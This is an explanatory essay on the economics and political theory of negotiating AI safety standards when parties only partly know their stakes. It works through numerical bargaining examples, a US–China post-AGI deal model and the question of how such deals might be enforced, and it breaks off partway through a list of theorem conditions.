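# Bargaining over AI safety standards when parties partly know their own stakes

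## How a safety rule creates winners and losers, and what the parties know about it

An AI safety standard is a rule, binding or voluntary, about how developers test, secure, release or report on their AI systems. Governments write some standards into law, companies promise others to the public or to one another, and states negotiate a few. These rules place the greatest burden on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A party's stake in a rule is what it gains or loses compared with having no rule, and stakes differ considerably between parties.

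Negotiators seldom know their stakes exactly, but they usually know something about them. A company with the largest data centres has good reason to think it will still be near the front in two years, but it might be wrong. It can therefore estimate how likely a safety rule is to favour it, without being certain. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have long disagreed about whether such partial knowledge makes agreement easier or harder, though most of them weren't writing about AI.

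Markets supply some safety without any rule. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI model to other businesses. Those businesses bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, which gives the seller a reason to invest in safety. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, notes that many harms fall on people who are neither buyers nor sellers, such as the victims of sexual images generated without their consent. A rule can therefore make the world as a whole better off and still divide the parties who have to agree on it. The market model leaves out this division because it assumes that the competing businesses are identical, so they have no reason to disagree about whom a rule favours.

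*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) divides cooperation between states into two phases. Governments first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then have to hold one another to it. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, the deal is easier to enforce, because cheating now would lose them cooperation later. But the terms also matter more, because everyone will live with them for longer, so a government may hold out for better ones.

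### Where the costs fall

Who pays for a safety rule depends on its details. A rule might apply only to developers whose training runs use more than a set amount of computation, or only to those with revenue above a set sum, and legislators have used both kinds of threshold. A developer below the threshold pays nothing, while one just above it pays the full cost of compliance, which is a heavier burden for a small company than a large one. Compliance at 10 million dollars a year takes a fifth of revenue from a company that brings in 50 million, but a tenth of one per cent from one that brings in 10 billion. The choice of measure also affects who is covered. A revenue threshold exempts a well-funded laboratory that has not sold anything yet, whereas a compute threshold covers that laboratory and rewards developers who learn to get the same capability from less computation.

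How heavy these costs are in practice is disputed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes an argument common among opponents of AI regulation, that compliance diverts money from innovation and can put a start-up that depends on venture capital out of business. The paper rejects the wider belief behind that argument, that countries must give up safety oversight to keep pace. In bargaining, even a modest cost is enough to set the parties against each other if it falls on only one side.

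Mandatory outside testing similarly favors large, established developers. The cost is mostly fixed for each model, whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million, and testing also brings weeks of waiting and the risk of exposing trade secrets. A developer with a large internal safety team already has most of the paperwork an outside tester will want. Dealing with a regulator also gets easier with practice, which helps the companies that have done it longest.

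Limits on publishing weights affect a different group. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers loses nothing if the law forbids publication, and may gain customers. The limits hurt developers who give their weights away to win users, businesses that build on those weights, and perhaps countries that rely on foreign open-weight models because they have no frontier developer of their own.

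The winners and losers from a compulsory delay between the end of training and release are harder to predict. Suppose every new model must wait 90 days. The company with the best model on sale gains because its competitors' new models arrive later. A company that has just finished training a better one loses 90 days of sales. Since companies overtake one another, the same company could gain or lose depending on the month the rule takes effect, and when it signs, it can only estimate which.

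### Raising rivals' costs

These effects may be accidental or intended. A firm can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells cheaply until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing loses the large firm money from the first day, and faster than it does its smaller victim. Raising rivals' costs avoids these losses and can be profitable even if the rivals stay in business. Firms with higher costs produce less, which allows a higher price. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which can exclude competitors at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

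They also worked out when the strategy pays, for a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The dominant firm gains if the rule pushes up the price it can charge by more than it pushes up its own average cost. In symbols, a sufficient condition is

ΔAC < ΔMC / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × f))

where ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC the rise in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), s the dominant firm's market share, and e and f measure how strongly customers and small suppliers respond to price. With half the market and both responses equal to 1, the divisor is 3, so the rule pays if it raises the small firms' marginal cost by more than three times as much as the dominant firm's average cost. If customers barely respond to price, any excess will do. The cost of testing an AI model is mostly fixed and hardly touches marginal cost, so there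 the effect would run through another channel that Salop and Scheffman describe: some small firms leave the market and others never enter.

In 2007 several dozen companies recalled toys, many of them contaminated with lead. The recalls involving Mattel, the largest American toy maker, covered more than 2 million toys. In response, Congress required outside laboratories to test products for children 12 and under. The Consumer Product Safety Commission then let Mattel use its own laboratories, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel* (2009). Michael Green, who directed an environmental health group in Oakland, called this a competitive advantage because smaller companies still had to pay independent laboratories from several hundred to many thousands of dollars. A year later the commission approved two more Mattel laboratories while small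 firms struggled with the cost of testing, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal (2010).

According to a statement on the CPSC's website (2011), a doll maker must send the hair, each button, every accessory and each colour of eye paint to an outside laboratory for testing, and later the finished doll as well. If the tests cost 5,000 dollars in total, they would add half a cent per doll in a run of a million and 10 dollars per doll in a run of 500. Few companies could test in-house instead. When the CPSC voted 5–0 to recognise four in-house laboratories, it had already recognised nearly 250 outside ones.

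This does not show that Mattel wanted the law in order to burden its competitors. The commission granted the exemption because Mattel had persuaded it that the in-house tests would protect children at least as well, and other companies had similar requests pending. But a small toy maker who had foreseen the outcome in 2008 would still have had good reason to oppose the testing rule or to ask for something in return. An AI testing rule that accepted a developer's internal test team in place of an outside one would similarly favor developers that have such teams.

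Firms can also change their stakes through their inventions. Puller (2006) modelled firms that develop cheaper ways to comply with environmental and safety rules. An invention may lead the regulator to tighten the standard, which raises the inventor's costs but may raise its competitors' costs more. Whether the firm has a reason to push the standard up or hold it down depends on how these two effects compare.

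### The arithmetic of a deal

The no-agreement outcome is what each party gets if the talks fail. The zone of agreement is the set of terms that every party prefers to that outcome, and if no terms qualify, there is no deal. Sometimes one party can make a deal possible by offering a side payment, which is money or a concession on another matter that compensates a party the rule would harm.

Suppose two firms, A and B, are considering a safety rule. If they adopt it, whichever firm ends up leading the market gains 14 and the other loses 4. If they don't, each gets 0. Let p be the probability that A will lead. Under the rule, A expects 14p − 4(1 − p), which is 18p − 4, and B expects 14 − 18p. These always add up to 10, so the firms together expect to gain from the rule at every value of p.

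| Chance that A leads (p) | A expects | B expects | Without a side payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | both accept |
| 0.7 | 8.6 | 1.4 | both accept |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | −2.2 | B refuses |
| 1 | 14 | −4 | B refuses |

If both firms are risk-neutral, meaning that they judge a gamble only by its average payoff, A accepts the rule when p is above 2/9 and B accepts it when p is below 7/9. They therefore agree when p is between those limits. At p = 0.9, B expects to lose 2.2 and refuses, so the joint gain of 10 is lost. A can restore agreement by paying B between 2.2, which covers B's expected loss, and 12.2, which is A's entire expected gain.

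A neater contract would have whichever firm ends up leading pay the other 9. Each firm then gets 5 no matter who leads, so p no longer matters. (Any agreed payment between 4 and 14 would leave both firms better off than no rule.) The difficulty comes in Fearon's enforcement phase, when someone has to establish, perhaps years later, which firm leads and then make it pay a competitor.

Payments like these are rarer in practice than in theory. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, observe that transfers that cause no economic distortion would remove the political obstacle to many good reforms, but that economists usually assume such transfers are unavailable. AI companies also have to consider competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a worry within the leading laboratories that even working together on safety could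 draw the attention of competition authorities, and Anthropic, one of those laboratories, has asked regulators to explain what the law permits. A payment from the market leader to its main competitor would presumably raise the same concern.

A rule can also compensate smaller firms by giving them longer to comply, or a government can pay compensation. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, subsidies raise both safety spending and profits but need public money, while audits and fines need no extra funds but cut profits. States have more to trade than firms, since they can link an AI rule to tariffs, technology or aid.

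The example sets the payoff from no agreement at zero for simplicity. When real AI talks fail, the parties go back to competing, and the outcome is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may have to trade safety measures against progress in their own AI industries, particularly if they believe that others are not taking comparable measures. A government's no-agreement outcome therefore depends on what its competitors do next, which can be as hard to predict as the effect of the rule.

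### Two veils

Philosophers have long asked which rules people would choose if they did not know whom the rules would favour. In the best-known version, John Rawls's veil of ignorance, parties choose principles of justice for their society without knowing who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls this a "thick" veil. The parties do not know their class, sex, talents, religion or aims in life, or even the history and wealth of their society. They know only general facts, such as how markets and human psychology work. The economist John Harsanyi used a thinner veil. His chooser knows everyone's circumstances and desires but not which of these people he is, and reasons as if he had an equal chance of being any of them. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman 2025) examines a recent argument by the philosopher Lara Buchak that relies on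 a version of this equal-chance assumption to defend a form of utilitarianism.

In the two-firm example, the choice of veil can change whether a chooser accepts the rule. When p is 0.9, the real B refuses. A chooser behind Harsanyi's veil has an even chance of being A, who expects 12.2, or B, who expects −2.2, so he accepts because his average is 5. That average is the same at any value of p, because he doesn't know which firm is his. Behind Rawls's veil, he has no probabilities to average. He might cautiously use maximin, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result is −4 under the rule and 0 without it, so he would reject the rule alone but welcome it if the leader paid the other firm 9. Rawls meant his veil for the basic institutions of a society, not for product standards, so this example only illustrates the logic.

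Actual negotiators know who they are but may not be able to foresee how a rule will affect them. This condition is called the veil of uncertainty, and the economist James Buchanan used it to argue for settling general rules early. His standard example, as a post on Econlib explains, was liability for accidents. People know a great deal about themselves, but hardly anyone knows whether he will cause the next accident or suffer from it. They can consult their own interests, using everything they know, and may still agree on a rule.

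In discussions of AI, it is easy to confuse imagining that you don't know your own stakes with actually not knowing them. *Other Cooperation Mechanisms*, an appendix to the AI Safety Book, lists the veil of ignorance among the ideas that could help groups resist competitive pressure, though it warns that the same mechanisms could foster collusion. A firm can adopt Rawls's or Harsanyi's point of view as a moral exercise, but its negotiators will still have an estimate of p, which is unlikely to be exactly one half.

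### Three things a party may not know

The most useful term here is Fernandez and Rodrik's "individual-specific uncertainty", which means that the total effect of a rule is known, but not who will gain and who will lose. They were writing about trade reform, where everyone might know what share of people will gain, but nobody in a declining industry could tell whether they would be among them. Similarly, both firms in the two-firm example know that one of them will gain 14 and the other will lose 4, for a net gain of 10, but neither knows which it will be.

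Firms may also be uncertain about a rule's total effect, apart from which of them gains. Outside testing might prevent a disaster that would have ruined the whole industry, or it might produce nothing except paperwork. Suppose the leader gains either 14 or only 2, while the other firm still loses 4. Together they then gain 10 or lose 2, and they may not know which. At p = 0.5, each firm expects 5 in the good case and −1 in the bad one, so they have no reason to disagree and would want the same research done before signing. Once p moves away from 0.5, the two kinds of uncertainty mix. At p = 0.9, for example, A expects to gain 1.4 even in the bad case, while B expects to lose.

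A party has private information when it knows something about its own stake or capability that the others do not. Suppose A has seen early results from its next model and puts p at 0.9, while B has not seen them and still puts p at 0.5. B expects to gain 5 from the rule, but A's better information implies an expected loss of 2.2 for B. If B suspects this, A's enthusiasm for the rule gives B a reason to distrust the rule. B needs A's information more than it needs further research into the rule, but A has little reason to share that information truthfully.

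AI negotiations usually involve all three at once, which makes it hard to tell from the outside why a particular deal failed. In the example, if both firms go only by expected gain, B's gain shrinks steadily as p rises from one half, and B signs at 0.77 but refuses at 0.78. Real negotiators may start to haggle, stall or call the terms unfair well before that. They may also disagree about p. If A puts its own chance of leading at 0.2 and B puts A's chance at 0.8, each expects to lose 0.4 and both refuse a deal with a joint gain of 10. If each is sure that it will lead, both sign, and one of them is mistaken. The evidence therefore needs to show how agreement changes as p moves away from one half, and what happens when the parties' estimates of p differ.

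## Theory: why not knowing one's stake can ease agreement

The best-known version of the argument comes from Buchanan and Tullock (1962), who asked in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* how many members of a group should have to consent before the group acts. If the number is small, members will often bear the cost of decisions they opposed. If it is close to everyone, bargaining becomes slow and expensive, because each member can withhold their vote until they get a bigger share. A sensible person wants the rule that minimizes the sum of these two costs.

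Their case that people could agree on such a rule has four premises:

1. The rule will govern a long series of later decisions.
2. Nobody can predict whether he will be on the winning or the losing side of any particular one.
3. Each person looks after his own interests, so the argument needs no goodwill.
4. The rule takes effect only if everyone accepts it.

Under the first three premises, a person expects to win on some issues and lose on others. He therefore chooses as if his position on each issue were more or less random, and everyone else has reason to choose the same way. Under the fourth premise, anyone who does foresee an advantage cannot impose it on the rest. Some disagreement may remain about how a rule will work in practice, but Buchanan and Tullock thought people could settle it by discussion, much as players can settle the rules of a game before they start.

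Buchanan and Tullock also listed the conditions a person must meet to push for a rule that favours himself. He must foresee the issues, foresee how the best general rule would decide some of them, dislike those results, and know of another rule that suits him better. They admitted that people often get this far. But his gains on those issues must also outweigh his losses on all the others, and he must win everyone else's agreement. A frontier developer with its own test laboratory easily meets the first four conditions when the issue is who may test AI models. It would find it much harder to judge whether its gains would outweigh its losses if the rule also covered incident reports and the release of model weights, and lasted ten years.

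In the two-firm example, a longer rule can get B to agree. When A's chance of leading was 0.9, B expected to lose 2.2 and refused. Suppose the rule covers three generations of models, and A's chance of leading is 0.9 in the first, 0.7 in the second and 0.5 in the third. B then expects −2.2, 1.4 and 5, a total of 4.2, so it signs. If A's chance stays at 0.9, B expects to lose 2.2 in each generation, or 6.6 in total, so the longer rule is worse for B than the short one. Fearon's reply, that parties haggle harder over terms that will bind them for longer, still applies.

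Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged this limit. They wrote that their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp, lasting divisions in which one group has a clear advantage from the start. Such a group would have no economic reason to give the others an equal part in government. They thought the analysis would apply again if people could move between groups. Its relevance to AI companies therefore depends largely on how often the lead changes hands.

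In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan argued that the more general and permanent a rule is, the harder it is for people to foresee how it will affect them. A dairy farmer will probably oppose a cut in milk subsidies, but he might support a rule that ends political interference with all prices, because he can't easily tell whether he would gain or lose from it. Negotiators can therefore create some of the uncertainty they need by writing a broader or longer-lasting rule.

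People who don't know their own stakes will still reject some rules. Brennan and Buchanan imagine a community that picks one citizen at random and lets him decide whom to imprison and for how long. Everyone has the same chance of being picked, but almost everyone would refuse the arrangement because the losses could be ruinous. AI developers would presumably object for the same reason to an authority that could close any of them without appeal, even if each thought itself no more likely than the others to be closed.

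It is less clear whether real uncertainty is ever deep enough for everyone to agree. *Constitutional Uncertainties*, a book chapter on criticisms of Buchanan and Tullock, points out that people want a high threshold of consent for proposals they dislike and a low one for proposals they like. They can agree on a single threshold more easily before they know which proposals are coming. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of Brennan and Buchanan's book, accepts that uncertainty greatly widens the scope for agreement, but leaves open whether this is enough to justify relying on unanimity.

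### Bargaining between states

The political scientist Oran Young applied similar ideas to international regimes, the agreed principles, rules and procedures that states follow on a particular subject. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), Young asked why states manage to form regimes for some cross-border problems but fail to do so for others that look much the same. He proposed a model called institutional bargaining. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zurn, 1995) describes the parties in this model as seeking consensus without full information about the payoffs open to them.

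Many bargaining models assume that the parties know every possible deal and only have to choose among the best ones, where any gain for one side is a loss for the other. Levy and colleagues call this misleading for the formation of regimes. Parties who don't know what is possible have a reason to search together for better arrangements as well as to argue over shares. They may also be unsure how a deal would affect them, which Young's *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) calls a veil of uncertainty, citing Brennan and Buchanan.

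Uncertainty is neither necessary nor sufficient for such agreements. Levy and colleagues note that some regimes come from deals between states that know clearly what each option would bring them. They also find that one or more individuals provided leadership at crucial moments in virtually every successful case. It isn't uncommon for the process to take two decades or more, as it did for Antarctica and the northern fur seal. If AI negotiations took that long, the parties would probably know who had won before they reached an agreement.

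### Insurance against losing

Buchanan and Tullock's argument can work for risk-neutral people. Uncertainty can also help people who dislike risk reach agreement, because it lets them insure one another. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to great powers before a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would rapidly speed up the development of better AI. In its main example, the United States and China both expect that, without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1.

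Forethought assumes that each power values resources by their logarithm, u(r) = log₁₀(r), so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The winner's 10,000 units are then worth 4, and the loser's single unit is worth 0. A power with an even chance of winning or losing has an expected utility of 2, the same as if it had 100 units for certain. An even split would give it 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

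Let p be the chance that the United States wins. Without a deal, the United States expects 4p and China expects 4(1 − p). Half of the resources is worth log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7. The United States therefore prefers an even split if 4p is below 3.7, or p is below about 0.925. Likewise, China prefers it if p is above about 0.075. Both powers would rather share equally than race if p is between about 8 and 92 per cent.

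They can still make a deal outside this range, but only an unequal one. The United States will accept any share above 10^(4p) units, and China any share above 10^(4(1 − p)) units. Forethought calls the amount left after both minimums are met "the surplus".

| Chance that the US wins (p) | US minimum | China's minimum | Surplus | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | both accept |
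| 0.9 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | both accept |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | US refuses |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | US refuses |

Some deal exists at every value of p short of certainty because the powers can divide resources in any proportion. Safety standards can seldom be divided so freely. If the parties are negotiating over whether every developer must pass an outside test, they usually can't adopt 40 per cent of the rule, so they may need side payments.

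The numbers also depend heavily on how much the parties dislike risk. A risk-neutral power would refuse an even split, because it would value an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than half of the resources. Forethought uses a milder form of risk aversion in a simpler example, where the value of resources rises with their square root. With that formula, the same gamble is worth about 2,550 units, and both powers accept an even split only when p is between about 0.30 and 0.70.

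The insurance argument also requires the outcome without an agreement to be risky. If the winner would get 9,000 units and the loser would keep 1,000, an even gamble would still be worth 3,000 units to a power with logarithmic values. Both powers would then accept an even split only if each one's chance of winning were between about 0.27 and 0.73. If each could count on keeping 5,000 units without a deal, they would have nothing to insure. A company that loses an argument over a testing standard usually stays in business, and shareholders who own parts of several AI companies may not mind much which of them leads. The insurance argument is therefore probably stronger for states that fear domination than for companies that fear temporary losses.

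### What the parties lose by waiting

Forethought also proves that the expected surplus shrinks as the parties learn more. If both powers reason well from the same evidence, today's p must equal the average of the values they expect p to take tomorrow, because otherwise they would already have changed their estimate. The surplus is largest at p = 0.5 and falls more and more steeply towards either end, so a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it.

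Suppose p is 0.8 and both powers are waiting for a test result that will move p to either 0.65 or 0.95 with equal probability. The surplus today is 8,409 units. It will rise to 9,577 if p falls to 0.65 but drop to 3,688 if p rises to 0.95, for an average of about 6,633.

The stronger side may still prefer to wait. If the powers always divide the surplus equally, the United States gets about 5,789 units by signing today. By waiting, it gets either 5,187 or 8,154, an average of about 6,670. Forethought responds that China can offer better terms now, so both sides can gain from an early deal.

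This works in the example, but the gain from an early deal is smaller than the fall in the expected surplus. If the powers are sure to reach a deal after the test result, they will still share all 10,000 units, so waiting only makes their shares riskier. Because both dislike risk, the United States would accept about 6,503 units today instead of waiting, and China would accept about 2,981. That leaves about 516 units to bargain over, compared with a fall of 1,776 in the expected surplus. An early deal is worth much more if waiting could mean no deal.

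The economist Jack Hirshleifer made the more general point in 1971 that public information can leave everyone worse off by removing the chance to insure. In a simpler example from Forethought, two parties face two equally likely outcomes. In one, A has 100 units and B has 25, and in the other the amounts are reversed. Under the square-root formula, each party values this gamble at 56.25 units, so both gain by agreeing to pool their resources and take 62.5 each. But if someone announces the outcome before they sign, whichever party has 100 will refuse. Beforehand, each would have given up as much as 6.25 units to prevent the announcement.

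In that example, nobody can use the information for anything else. Negotiators of AI standards also learn things that help them write better rules. Treaty models with learning weigh this benefit against the lost insurance. If researchers find out which tests detect dangerous behaviour, a testing rule becomes more valuable to everyone. From a leak about whose next model is best, the parties mainly learn who would bear the burden of the deal.

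The philosopher Nick Bostrom and co-authors had earlier claimed that it is easier to agree on sharing the benefits of AI before anyone knows who will lead. Forethought's model supports this claim for two risk-averse powers that agree on the odds. If each instead put its own chance of winning at 0.95, their minimum demands would total about 12,600 units, more than there is to share.

### Keeping the deal once the winner is known

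A deal signed under uncertainty is useful only if it lasts after the parties learn their stakes, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Buchanan and Tullock's citizens expect to win some votes and lose others, so those who win one vote still need the rules for later ones, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage may never need the deal again.

In Forethought's model, the dislike of risk that leads the powers to sign also keeps them in the agreement for a while. If breaking an even split means returning to the same race, a power gains by leaving only once its chance of winning passes 92.5 per cent. The temptation then grows, and a power certain to win can double its share from 5,000 units to 10,000 by leaving. Forethought points out that sanctions and a damaged reputation would not deter a state that could gain so much by breaking its promise.

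Many international regimes have outlasted the conditions that produced them. Levy and colleagues give the example of GATT, the trade agreement that the United States led other countries to create in the 1940s. America's economic dominance declined from the 1970s, but the agreement survived the economic crises of the late 1970s and early 1990s. When East-West relations worsened from 1979 to 1984, regimes for protecting the Baltic Sea and managing disputes over Berlin kept working. In the same period, conditions grew worse for foreign journalists, whose work no regime covered.

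A treaty can also help those within a government who want to keep it. Levy and colleagues report Harald Müller's finding that influential agencies in both Washington and Moscow wanted policies that would have broken the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Their opponents used the treaty to resist them. These cases are encouraging, but no state in them stood to gain nearly everything by leaving. International regimes have failed after a radical change of government, as when Nazi Germany abandoned almost all the Weimar Republic's institutional commitments.

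Forethought considers several ways to make a deal last. The one closest to past arms control is balanced growth, in which both powers expand in step and each punishes the other's small violations. This requires that each can see what the other is doing, that no single violation can be decisive, and that both care enough about the future. In the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, satellites and on-site inspections helped each side see what the other was doing. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped prevent any single violation from being decisive by keeping both countries vulnerable. With AI, however, a power might build up the decisive technology in secret.

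Under staged renegotiation, the first deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate the rest later. Neither side would then have to sign away a distant future it cannot picture. Forethought thinks the Antarctic Treaty's review clause may have made that treaty possible for a similar reason. But p might move from 0.5 to 0.95 during those 20 years. China would then accept anything above 1.6 units in the second negotiation, so the first deal would have given it little insurance. As the end date approached, both sides would also have a reason to race for a stronger position, which could break up the first deal early.

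A power could also use AI to bind itself. It might give AI systems the authority to retaliate against a violation even when retaliation no longer served its interests, or to damage its own side if its leaders broke the deal. Forethought compares this with Dead Hand, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, but expects that AI could answer a small violation with a proportionate response. But the other power might not be able to verify what the system would do, and a false alarm could set off the punishment.

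The powers might instead build an enforcer together, such as a joint military force run by AI systems bound to the treaty. In the past, any enforcer strong enough to control great powers would have been the most valuable thing for one of them to capture. Forethought suggests that putting AI systems in control could, in principle, make tampering very difficult. A slower approach is to merge functions until each side depends on the other, as European countries did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currency.

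The most promising of these methods need AI that both sides trust, but the deal is most valuable early, when such systems would be largely untested. Forethought is "fairly unsure" whether enforcement would work, though more hopeful than not. It also suggests a more modest deal. If the two powers promise to pool only a tenth of whatever they end up with and divide that equally, the winner keeps about 9,500 units and the loser gets about 501. With even odds and logarithmic values, each power would value this deal as much as a guaranteed 2,180 units or so, compared with 100 if there is no deal. The winner could gain only about 500 units by breaking its promise, compared with 5,000 if the powers had agreed to split everything equally.

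Companies have an easier problem because they can use courts. In the two-firm example, a court could in principle make the leading firm pay the other 9. But a promise to share a fortune that doesn't exist yet is harder to enforce. Nobody can place that money with a third party in advance, and Forethought notes that most common-law countries generally don't let people sign over income from a contract that hasn't been made.

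### Signing before understanding the deal

Even if a deal holds, the parties may have been unwise to make it. Someone who insures a house that never burns down gets no payout, but the decision was still reasonable. Forethought is more concerned about people who later realise that they reasoned poorly even given what they knew when they signed. For example, a person might sell his claim to future resources because he can't imagine needing more, and only later see what he could have done with them.

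In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A few insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A small country negotiating early over AI could be in a similar position if the richer parties alone understood what the terms were worth.

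An early safety standard can also contain a technical mistake. If governments fixed a compute threshold for twenty years, more efficient training could let later developers escape the rule. Buchanan's argument favours durable rules because they make winners harder to predict, but durability also makes such a mistake more harmful.

Forethought proposes safeguards, though it admits that none is foolproof. A test of understanding could keep out parties who don't grasp the terms, but someone would have to decide what counts as understanding. A cap, perhaps 10 per cent of a person's future resources, would limit the damage from a bad decision. The parties could also agree in advance to cancel the deal if a future AI model finds that one of them seriously misjudged it. The model would have to distinguish a real mistake from a loser's regret, and a winner who wanted to keep everything would have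 an incentive to claim that it had misjudged the deal.

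## Theory: why not knowing one's stake can block agreement

The insurance argument works because racing is risky and agreeing is safe. But with many safety rules, firms know roughly how they will do without the rule, but not whether the rule will hurt them. Fernandez and Rodrik showed that people in this position can vote down a reform that most of them would support once it was in place. In their model, this can happen even though nobody dislikes risk or makes a mistake, because some people can't tell whether they will win or lose.

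Suppose five firms vote on a testing rule that needs three votes to pass. Two already have testing teams and know they will gain 3 each. Of the other three, one will gain 3 and two will lose 3 each, but none knows which it will be. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 3 and a two-in-three chance of losing 3, so it expects to lose 1. All three vote no, and the rule fails 3 to 2. Yet if the firms had adopted it, three would have gained, the five together would have gained 3, and the rule would have survived a second vote.

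Ignorance can also help a rule pass. Suppose instead that one firm is sure to gain 10. Of the other four, one will gain 10 and three will lose 2 each, but none of them knows which it will be. Each of the four expects to gain 1, so all five vote yes. A year later, the three losing firms know they have lost and can repeal the rule by 3 votes to 2.

Over time these two cases don't balance out. Once a rule is in force, firms find out who gains and who loses, and they may reverse their decision. If they reject the rule, they don't find this out, so they have no reason to vote differently next time. Good rules that fail therefore tend to stay rejected, while some that pass are later reversed. This is the "status quo bias" in the title of Fernandez and Rodrik's article.

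The prospect of repeal can also cause a rule to fail at the first vote. Suppose every firm in the second example has to spend 1.5 on a testing team before the rule takes effect. If the rule were sure to last two years, each of the four uncertain firms would expect to gain 2 and vote yes. If they foresee repeal after one year, they expect to gain only 1, less than the team costs, so they vote no.

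Fernandez and Rodrik give four examples from trade policy. In Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, authoritarian governments opened the economy against the wishes of business, and business later became the reforms' strongest defender. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the firms that lost most may have closed by then, and these countries are the best-known successes.

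Antonio Ciccone, in a 2004 comment on Fernandez and Rodrik, argued that uncertainty may also help a reform to last. People move into the activities the reform rewards and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known from the start how it would affect them. A developer that has built a testing team to comply with a rule it disliked may likewise want its competitors to keep needing one.

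Whether uncertainty can block agreement depends heavily on the voting rule. If the testing rule in the first example needed all five votes, it would fail even with full knowledge, because the two losers would veto it. And if a rule would leave every firm better off however things turned out, every firm would expect to gain before it knew its place. So among parties that don't mind risk and agree on the odds, uncertainty about who will gain can remove vetoes, but it can't block a unanimous deal that full knowledge would allow. This explains part of the disagreement between Fernandez and Rodrik, who assumed a majority vote, and Buchanan and Tullock, who wanted everyone's consent. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so it is closer to Buchanan and Tullock's case, while a legislature is closer to Fernandez and Rodrik's.

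Side payments could get the testing rule adopted. The two sure winners need one more vote, which they could buy for slightly more than 1. Even paying all three uncertain firms 1.2 each would cost 3.6 and leave the sure winners with 2.4 between them. They might prefer to promise that the winners will compensate the losers afterwards, so that nobody pays a firm that turns out to gain. But once the rule is in place, three of the five firms are winners and can vote to cancel the compensation. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that the uncertain firms may foresee this and not believe the promise. Paying in advance avoids this problem.

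### When the rule is the gamble

In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, a bigger reform can win support where a smaller one fails, because it gives people more reason to adapt. They add that this may not hold if people dislike risk, since a bigger reform is also riskier.

The two-firm example shows how much this can matter. Under the rule in that example, the leading firm gains 14 and the other loses 4. Risk-neutral firms both accept it if A's chance of leading, p, is between about 0.22 and 0.78. Now suppose that each firm starts with 5 units of capital and values capital by its square root. The rule would leave the leader with 19 units and the other firm with 1, and without it both keep 5. A accepts if

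p√19 + (1 − p)√1 > √5

which means that p has to be above about 0.37. By the same reasoning, B accepts only if p is below about 0.63.

If the firms value capital by its logarithm, no value of p makes both willing to sign. Even at p = 0.5, the rule is worth only as much to each firm as a guaranteed 4.4 units or so, and each would rather keep its 5. Neither firm signs, even though the rule would double their capital on average.

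| Attitude to risk | Starting capital | A accepts if p is above | B accepts if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | any | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Square root | 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Logarithm | 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Logarithm | 50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The last row shows that a firm's size matters as much as its attitude to risk. If A has 50 units of capital and B has 5, both with logarithmic values, they sign only when p is between 0.25 and 0.45. A loss of 4 is minor for A but would take four of B's 5 units, so B signs only if it is more likely than A to gain.

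Dislike of risk had the opposite effect in the example of the United States and China, because there it was the race that could ruin one of them. If the leading firm promises to pay 9 to the other, the rule is no longer a gamble, and both firms accept it however much they dislike risk. Such a promise is harder to arrange between states. Fearon notes that very risk-averse states that can't predict their relative gains might in principle prefer the status quo to every possible division.

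### What each side keeps to itself

So far both firms have had the same information. Suppose now that A has tested its next model and knows whether its chance of leading is 0.9 or 0.1, while B knows only that the two are equally likely. A supports the rule only when its chance is 0.9. B expects to lose in that case, so B should refuse whenever A says yes. The rule therefore never passes, although both firms would have signed if neither had seen the test result.

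The 9-unit payment from the leader would solve this problem too, since B would then gain 5 whatever A's test had shown.

A might instead offer to buy B's consent, but both then have a reason to misstate what the rule is worth to them. B gains by exaggerating its loss and A by playing down its gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no way of conducting such talks can completely solve this problem. They considered a seller and a buyer who haggle over a single object, which here would be B's consent. Their theorem has five conditions:

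1. Each party knows its own value for the object but not the other's, and neither value gives any clue to the other.
2. Each value can fall anywhere within a known range, and the two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile.
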